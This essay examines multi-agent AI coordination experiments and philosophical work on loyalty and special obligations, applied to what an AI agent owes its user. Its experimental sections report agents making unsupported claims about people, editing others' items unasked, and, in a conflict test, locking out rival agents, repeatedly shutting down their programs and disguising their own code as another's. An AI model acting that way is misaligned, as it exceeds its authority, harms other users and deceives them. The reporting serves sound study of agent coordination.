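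The agents also made unsupported claims about people, such as their preferences or health. At least one such claim appeared in 58% of Opus 5's team runs and 53% of Sonnet 5's. These claims could lead to duplication, neglect or clashing interventions, but they would not mislead agents that already knew the facts. Paliskara and colleagues do not claim that they caused the low scores, and some came after the order was placed. The researchers used Opus 5 to identify the claims, including those in its own teams' runs, and did not check its labels against human judgments.

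Duplication seems to have mattered least. In the clinic, Sonnet 5 teams reached 82.9% when their instructions included a warning that the agents were wasting time by all searching the same calendar for openings that did not exist. They reached 91.8% when that warning was replaced with an instruction to act on news about a patient even if it came from another caller.

### Different remedies for different failures

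For the computing budget, the researchers added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own. In some versions, only the lead could make changes to jobs. In others, every agent could, but the users had told their agents to follow the lead's decisions. Both arrangements outperformed the leaderless team at every team size, by between 13 and 57 percentage points. The lead succeeded even without exclusive control, much as in the two doctors' case, where a recognized right to decide was enough without anyone enforcing it.

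When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator. This does not show that a team with a lead is better than a single agent serving everyone, because the lead knew it should maximize value, whereas the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone."

In the hardest scenario of the software release environment, naming a lead without giving it guidance reduced the score from 65% to 38% with Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% with Sonnet 5. The scores rose to 95% and 96% when the release manager supplied an order of priority and the lead immediately dropped the last repair on the list. Opus 5 agents that knew the order reached 97% without a lead. Sonnet 5 agents reached 67% with the order alone and 95% when they were also told to drop the last repair. These results come from only about five runs of each version,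 but they suggest that clear priorities mattered more than having somebody in charge.

Giving one agent the sole right to place the order did nothing for the personal assistants. The researchers reran team runs that had failed, and measured how often the request survived the second time:

| | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **No change** | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| **Only a lead can place the order** | 47.4% | 29.4% |
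| **No ordering with unread messages** | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Appointing a lead does not address the cause of the failure, because a lead can still order before reading its messages, but blocking the order until the agent has read them does. Written house rules also helped, though less reliably. One rule for food orders told agents not to change another person's items until that person's agent had agreed. Even with the house rules in place, more than 90% of the harmful edits to other people's items came before any message from the owner's agent.

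In the clinic, the best instructions told agents to book urgent patients that day, act on what other callers said, and finish the booking before ending the call. They raised the teams' scores to 95.3% with Opus 5 and 91.8% with Sonnet 5, above the coordinators' 84.3% and 74.2%. But the coordinators did not receive these instructions, which might have helped them too.

All these remedies need somebody with the authority to introduce them. A research group can appoint a lead, and a delivery company can block an order. When agents working for strangers share a workspace, there may be nobody with the authority to do either.

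### When no compromise satisfies everyone

The users in these scenarios mostly had room for compromise. Anthropic tested a case with no such room by telling three agents to rewrite the same program in three different languages. All three ran the same model, and none knew about the others at first.

Each agent soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own code as somebody else's. This is an extreme form of clashing intervention. Over 120 runs per model, most conflicts between agents running Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the others or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of these an agent first locked the others out and then reversed the lockout.

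Agents that made a truce often cleaned up their sabotage and asked a human to decide. In one case Anthropic describes, the agents held a tournament to see whose version performed best, and the losers let the winner keep the program. Knowing each other's instructions from the start would have prevented the false suspicions, but the agents would still have needed a way to choose one language. A single agent with all three instructions would face the same choice, though it would have no other agents to fight.

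This kind of trouble can also arise without separate users. *CooperBench*, a test of coding agents that work together, found that success was 30% lower on average than when agents worked individually. The agents sent vague or badly timed messages, broke commitments and had wrong expectations about each other's plans. Some of the teams' disadvantage in the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues may therefore come from dividing the work rather than from serving different people.

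### What a single agent has to weigh

If Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa each have their own agent, there are boundaries between their requests that the agents have to coordinate across. A single agent for all four removes those boundaries. It can see that Rosa's job can wait and stop it without negotiating, but it also has to decide how much each person's wishes count.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes this as a decision with several objectives, in which each user has a weight and the agent must stay within limits such as privacy rules. Suppose the remaining tokens are enough for either an experiment worth 3 to Viktor or checks worth 2 to Omar. With equal weights, the agent should run Viktor's experiment. If Omar's wishes count twice as much, his checks are worth 4 and should go first. The agent cannot work out the weights by learning more about the jobs.

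The tests in that paper fix the weights by rule, for instance by ranking the users or treating them equally. Agents still had difficulty serving several users at once. According to a summary of the benchmark, *Muses-Bench*, the best model averaged 85.6%, and none exceeded 64.8% at arranging meetings. One model scored 99.6% for protecting private information but only 60.1% for being useful. Privacy matters more when one agent serves everybody, because the coordinator of the office dinner could read personal notes about all four colleagues, including the one on Darius's health.

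Paliskara and colleagues also had to choose weights, because their scores for the computing and software environments depend on what each job or repair is worth. They chose values to match the priorities that the users' messages implied. When they tried other values that kept the same order, the number of scenarios that the coordinator won changed by at most two for each model. This is good evidence that the exact numbers did not matter, but it does not test the order itself. Viktor might think that his paper matters more than Nadia's review, and a coordinator that followed the researchers' order would then overrule him.

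The split that gives the highest total can also be very uneven. The instructions that worked so well for the computing lead described giving a user nothing as "a normal, defensible outcome". A user might reasonably prefer an agent that argues for a share. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, in which agents arrange meetings and negotiate purchases, scores each agent on how much value it gets for its own user and how carefully it goes about it. An agent that kept all of Omar's routine checks running could do well on those measures while lowering the group's total.

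## How much loyalty the coordination argument supports

People expect a lawyer, a doctor or a government to be on the side of those it serves, and many users will expect the same of an AI agent. Goodin's lifeguard rescues whoever is in trouble on her beach. She is not on any swimmer's side in this sense, and she can do her job without caring about one swimmer more than another. So a reason for dividing work among agents may not justify loyalty.

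"Loyalty" can mean at least four things that an assigned agent might do. If Ann and Ben are doctors, Ann might:

- **Handle her own cases:** she treats the patients on her list and leaves Ben's to him.
- **Keep them over time:** she is still treating the same patients next month.
- **Argue for them:** she presses for her patient to get the scanner when Ben's patient wants it too.
- **Give them extra weight:** she gives her patient the last dose of a drug although Ben's patient would benefit more.

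These can occur separately. Ann could treat her own patients every day without ever arguing for them, and a lawyer can argue for a client whose interests he thinks matter no more than the other side's.

### The test of a rotating rota

Suppose three doctors, Ann, Ben and Cara, have ten patients each, and every morning each doctor's list passes to the next doctor. Each day every patient has exactly one doctor, so no doctor prescribes a drug that clashes with a colleague's and no patient goes untreated. The rota prevents the failures that assignment is meant to prevent, though no doctor keeps a patient for more than a day at a time. Avoiding interference is therefore a reason for Ann to handle her own cases, but not in itself a reason for lasting attachment to them.

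Handovers are a small exception, because both doctors might act, or neither, when a patient changes doctor. With 30 patients, six changes in a week make 180 handovers, and if one in a hundred goes wrong, about two patients will suffer. A surgeon also shouldn't leave halfway through an operation because a shift has ended. This favors fewer handovers, at sensible times, but a yearly rota would be enough. If the doctors had common knowledge of the rota and of every patient's condition, even daily handovers would rarely go wrong.

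The usual reason for keeping the same doctor is that she knows the patient. That reason would disappear if every doctor had unlimited knowledge. Patients would still find a familiar doctor comforting, but that comfort has nothing to do with preventing doctors from interfering with each other's work.

Coordination doesn't require doctors to argue for their own patients either. Three doctors with one scanner need a rule about whose patient goes first, and a clerk can apply the rule without hearing their arguments. Advocacy is useful mainly when it gives the clerk new facts, or when the doctors disagree about what matters.

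Giving extra weight to one's own patient can even create a conflict. Suppose the last dose would be worth 5 to Ann's patient and 6 to Ben's. If both doctors count all patients equally, they agree that Ben's patient should have it. If each multiplies the benefit to their own patient by 1.5, Ann values the dose at 7.5 for her patient and 6 for Ben's, Ben values it at 9 for his patient and 5 for Ann's, and both claim it.

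| | Does avoiding interference require it? | What else might justify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Handling one's own cases** | Yes, if the agents cannot divide the work as they go | Specialization |
| **Keeping them over time** | Only until it is safe to hand them over | Knowledge of the case, or a personal bond |
| **Arguing for them** | No | Missing facts, or different values |
| **Giving them extra weight** | No | A promise, or a relationship worth having for its own sake |

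### Jackson's two plans for policing a crowd

The philosopher Frank Jackson drew a more generous conclusion from the division of work. Consequentialism judges acts by how much good they do, so it seems to condemn special attention to family and friends. *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson 1991) defends consequentialism against this objection with the example of a police inspector who has to control a large soccer crowd.

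Under the scatter plan, every officer roams through the whole crowd and does good wherever possible, on the ground that all the spectators matter equally. Under the sector plan, each officer looks after one part of the crowd. Jackson thinks the sector plan is obviously better, although it makes officers concentrate on some spectators and mostly ignore the rest. He has three main reasons:

| Reason for the sector plan | Does it depend on limited knowledge? |
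|---|---|
| Officers will not get in each other's way | No |
| Officers will learn what is going on in their sectors and where trouble may start | Yes |
| No part of the crowd will be without an officer | In part, since fully informed officers would see a gap but would still have to settle who fills it |

The plan allows an officer to leave a sector if another is going badly and one more officer would make a big difference there.

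An officer who follows this plan can look partial. Suppose there are ten sectors with one officer each, and a fight in sector 3 needs one more officer. If they all go where the need is greatest, nine officers arrive and leave their own sectors empty. The plan can prevent this by having officers stay put unless the need elsewhere is much greater. They will then act as if their own spectators counted for more, but the rule only settles who should move, and it doesn't imply that those spectators' injuries matter more. Naming the officer in sector 4 as the first to help would work better, because nine officers with the same bias toward their own sectors may all stay or all leave.

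The inspector could also move every officer to the next sector at half-time. The officers would lose the benefit of what they had learned about their old sectors, but they would collide no more than before.

Jackson needs further premises to extend the argument from sectors to families. One is that people with limited knowledge can better predict how their actions will affect a small, familiar group. Another, about the agent's character, is that people are more likely to see a long effort through for someone they love. These premises give actual parents good reasons to focus on their own children. But a parent with unlimited knowledge would know as much about a stranger's child as about her own, and one with perfect motivation would work as hard for either.

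Crooked Timber (2003), a group blog, calls Jackson's claims about the efficiency of looking after one's own bold and offers an argument that doesn't need them. If you had to choose a world to live in without knowing who you would be, you would probably prefer one where parents love their children to one where everybody impartially maximizes the good. This argument supports much more loyalty than the sector plan does, but it relies on the value of being loved rather than the risk of collisions.

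### Shue on duties that need institutions

Henry Shue's article *Mediating Duties*, published in the same 1988 issue of *Ethics* as Goodin's, gives another reason for dividing responsibility. One person can refrain from assaulting everyone on earth at once but cannot feed them all. Shue concludes that positive duties, which require people to provide something, must be divided among people, and that institutions should mediate between those who have a right to help and those who owe it.

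Shue argues that institutions make help more efficient and give helpers some respite, since a conscientious person could never stop if nobody's share were limited. He adds that where no suitable institution exists, people have a duty to help create one. Goodin agrees that institutions are crucial and points out that they have to specify what each agent must do as well as who must do it. Even a parent's duty to provide a "healthful diet" needs somebody to fill in the details.

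Even fully informed helpers would need respite, because a person who knows where every hungry child lives still gets tired. This need is a reason to limit what each helper owes, but it doesn't tie the helper to particular people. A taxpayer can do her share through a food program without knowing who eats the food, and the program can change its staff every week.

### When Goodin allows a state to put its own citizens first

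Goodin collects examples from international law in which states may treat their own citizens worse than foreigners, so shared citizenship does not simply make every duty stronger. A state may conscript its citizens but generally not foreigners, and it may tax citizens who live abroad. It may dam a river at the expense of its own citizens downstream, but not at the expense of foreigners across a border.

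Goodin's explanation is that each state has the job of looking after its own citizens, which includes running schemes that demand occasional sacrifices from them so that all may prosper. It has no such job for foreigners, so it mostly has to leave them as it found them. On this view, looking after its own citizens does not involve thinking that they matter more.

His condition for putting citizens first is that everyone else has a protector too, and it is met only if those protectors are competent. He compares this with the law, where attorneys may fight as hard as they can for their clients if, and only if, everyone has legal representation. A government that wants to advocate only for its own citizens therefore has a duty to make sure everyone else has a capable advocate.

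Protectors also need resources. Imagine two countries of 100 people each, one with food for 150 and the other with food for 50. If each government feeds only its own citizens, 50 people go hungry even though everybody has a protector. Goodin thinks that in such cases someone should redraw the assignments or transfer resources, and that states that cannot do their job need reform or assistance.

The political theorist David Miller objected that Goodin's model puts the badly off in charge of the badly off and the well off in charge of the well off. Goodin replies that this is a criticism of existing borders, and that his model supports it, since a sensible assignment would not match people with protectors in that way. This is a fair defense of the theory, but it means the theory gives little support to existing loyalties. Goodin accepts this, writing that in the present world it is "often—perhaps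 ordinarily—wrong" to give priority to compatriots' claims.

Some critics thought that if borders are only an administrative device, a very poor state ought to volunteer to become a rich state's colony. Goodin answers that this would follow from his model only if the poor state's citizens had no strong interest in governing themselves and the colonial power looked after them instead of exploiting them. He thinks people find the suggestion absurd because they believe at least one of these conditions is false.

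He is less convincing about the well-off Swedes who could send all their food abroad and leave the welfare state to feed their children. He replies that their duty is to press for their country as a whole to help. This reply makes sense for Swedes in general, since the welfare state could hardly cope if every family stopped feeding its children, but it could cope if only one did. If the parents knew for certain that their food would do more good abroad and that their children would eat just as well, coordination would give them little reason to keep the food. Most people would still think the parents were responsible for feeding their children.

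### Duties that do not come from an assignment

Many philosophers think that the parents' duty has force of its own. In *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), William Godwin imagined a burning house from which you could save only one of two people. Goodin retells the case with your mother and a great public benefactor. Godwin would save the benefactor, and asked what magic there was in the word "my", but few people since have found his answer as easy to accept as he did.

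The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on special obligations uses a less dramatic case. You can give a friend a benefit of *x* or a stranger a benefit of *x* + 1, with no other effects on you, the friendship or anybody else. A consequentialist has to favor the stranger. The entry objects that a duty derived from the general good disappears as soon as neglecting your friend would do slightly more good, so it was never a duty to your friend.

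Michael Smith gives a similar example in *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*. Bloggs has $100 to give away and believes that a stranger would gain slightly more from it than his child would. He gives it to his child, which shows that he cares more about his child than about strangers. Bloggs has no doubt about the consequences, so neither Jackson's point about limited knowledge nor the risk of interference can justify his choice.

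Adding further good consequences to the calculation may not help. A consequentialist could treat parents' looking after their own children as valuable in itself. But then a father ought to neglect his child whenever doing so would let two other fathers look after theirs. Jeske and Fumerton, in *Relatives and Relativism*, argue that critics can always construct such cases. They acknowledge that the argument rests on intuitions, which might change once people think about the other families.

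The philosopher Samuel Scheffler explains where an independent duty could come from. He argues that valuing a friendship for its own sake partly means seeing it as a source of special responsibilities. If you have good reason to value the friendship this way, you also have good reason to accept those responsibilities. He rejects Goodin's view because it treats relationships as mere tools for doing good efficiently.

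Abizadeh and Gilabert (2008), in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*, accept that friendship is valuable for its own sake, but only when it is part of human well-being. An abusive relationship therefore creates no special responsibilities, however much the people in it value it. They conclude that loyalty to friends belongs within a morality of equal concern for everyone. This limits what Scheffler's argument can justify, but it doesn't restore Goodin's view, since they also deny that friends matter only as efficient means.

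The critics seem right about families and friends. Suppose a town rotated its children every week among equally kind, capable and fully informed adults. The adults wouldn't get in each other's way and no child would go hungry, but the children would lose something important. Swimmers don't lose anything like that when one lifeguard relieves another. The children's loss suggests that parents' duties have a source besides the division of work. It doesn't show that the duties of lifeguards or government officials have that source too.

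### What an AI agent may do for its user

An AI agent's position is usually more like a lifeguard's than a parent's. The company that runs it could replace it every morning with another copy that has the same notes, and the user might not notice.

Suppose Ben has a sore knee, and his agent is trying to get him a clinic's last appointment today. Ann has an infected wound and needs the appointment more. If Ann has a capable agent and a receptionist decides between the requests, Ben's agent may ask for the appointment and leave Ann's agent to explain her need. Ben's agent does not have to search for patients who are worse off. But it should not exaggerate his pain, because separate advocates are useful only if they give the receptionist better information.

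If the clinic's software gives the appointment to whichever agent asks first, it matters much less that Ann has an agent. Nobody compares the two needs, so Ben may get the appointment because his agent is faster. If his agent knows about Ann's wound, the division of work gives it no reason to ask before Ann's does. If everyone had unlimited knowledge, even arguing their cases to the receptionist would be pointless unless the agents disagreed about how to weigh the two needs.

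Ann's agent might also be much worse than Ben's. If users with more money can buy better agents, this raises a complaint similar to Miller's about rich and poor countries. By Goodin's standard, Ben's agent could not excuse hard bargaining by pointing out that Ann had an agent too, since hers might be incompetent. Ben's agent should at least pass on what it knows about her wound, if it is allowed to.

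If Ann has no agent at all, Ben's agent should not press his claim to her disadvantage. It should tell the receptionist about her and let the clinic decide. It need not take over her affairs, since other agents may have noticed her too, and if they all booked for her, they could fill the calendar with duplicates.

The case is different if Ben already has the appointment. His agent knows that Ann needs it more, but it would exceed its authority by giving the appointment away without asking him. If agents could do that whenever they judged someone else's need to be greater, nobody could rely on a booking. The agent can tell Ben about Ann and let him choose. He may well have a duty to give way, and using an agent does not relieve him of it.

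Ben may also have a claim on his agent that does not depend on coordination. If the company promised him that the agent would act in his interests, he can object when the agent spends his money or time on strangers, even if they need the help more. Such a promise can justify more loyalty than the division of work does, but the company cannot make it right for the agent to do something to Ann that would be wrong if Ben did it himself.
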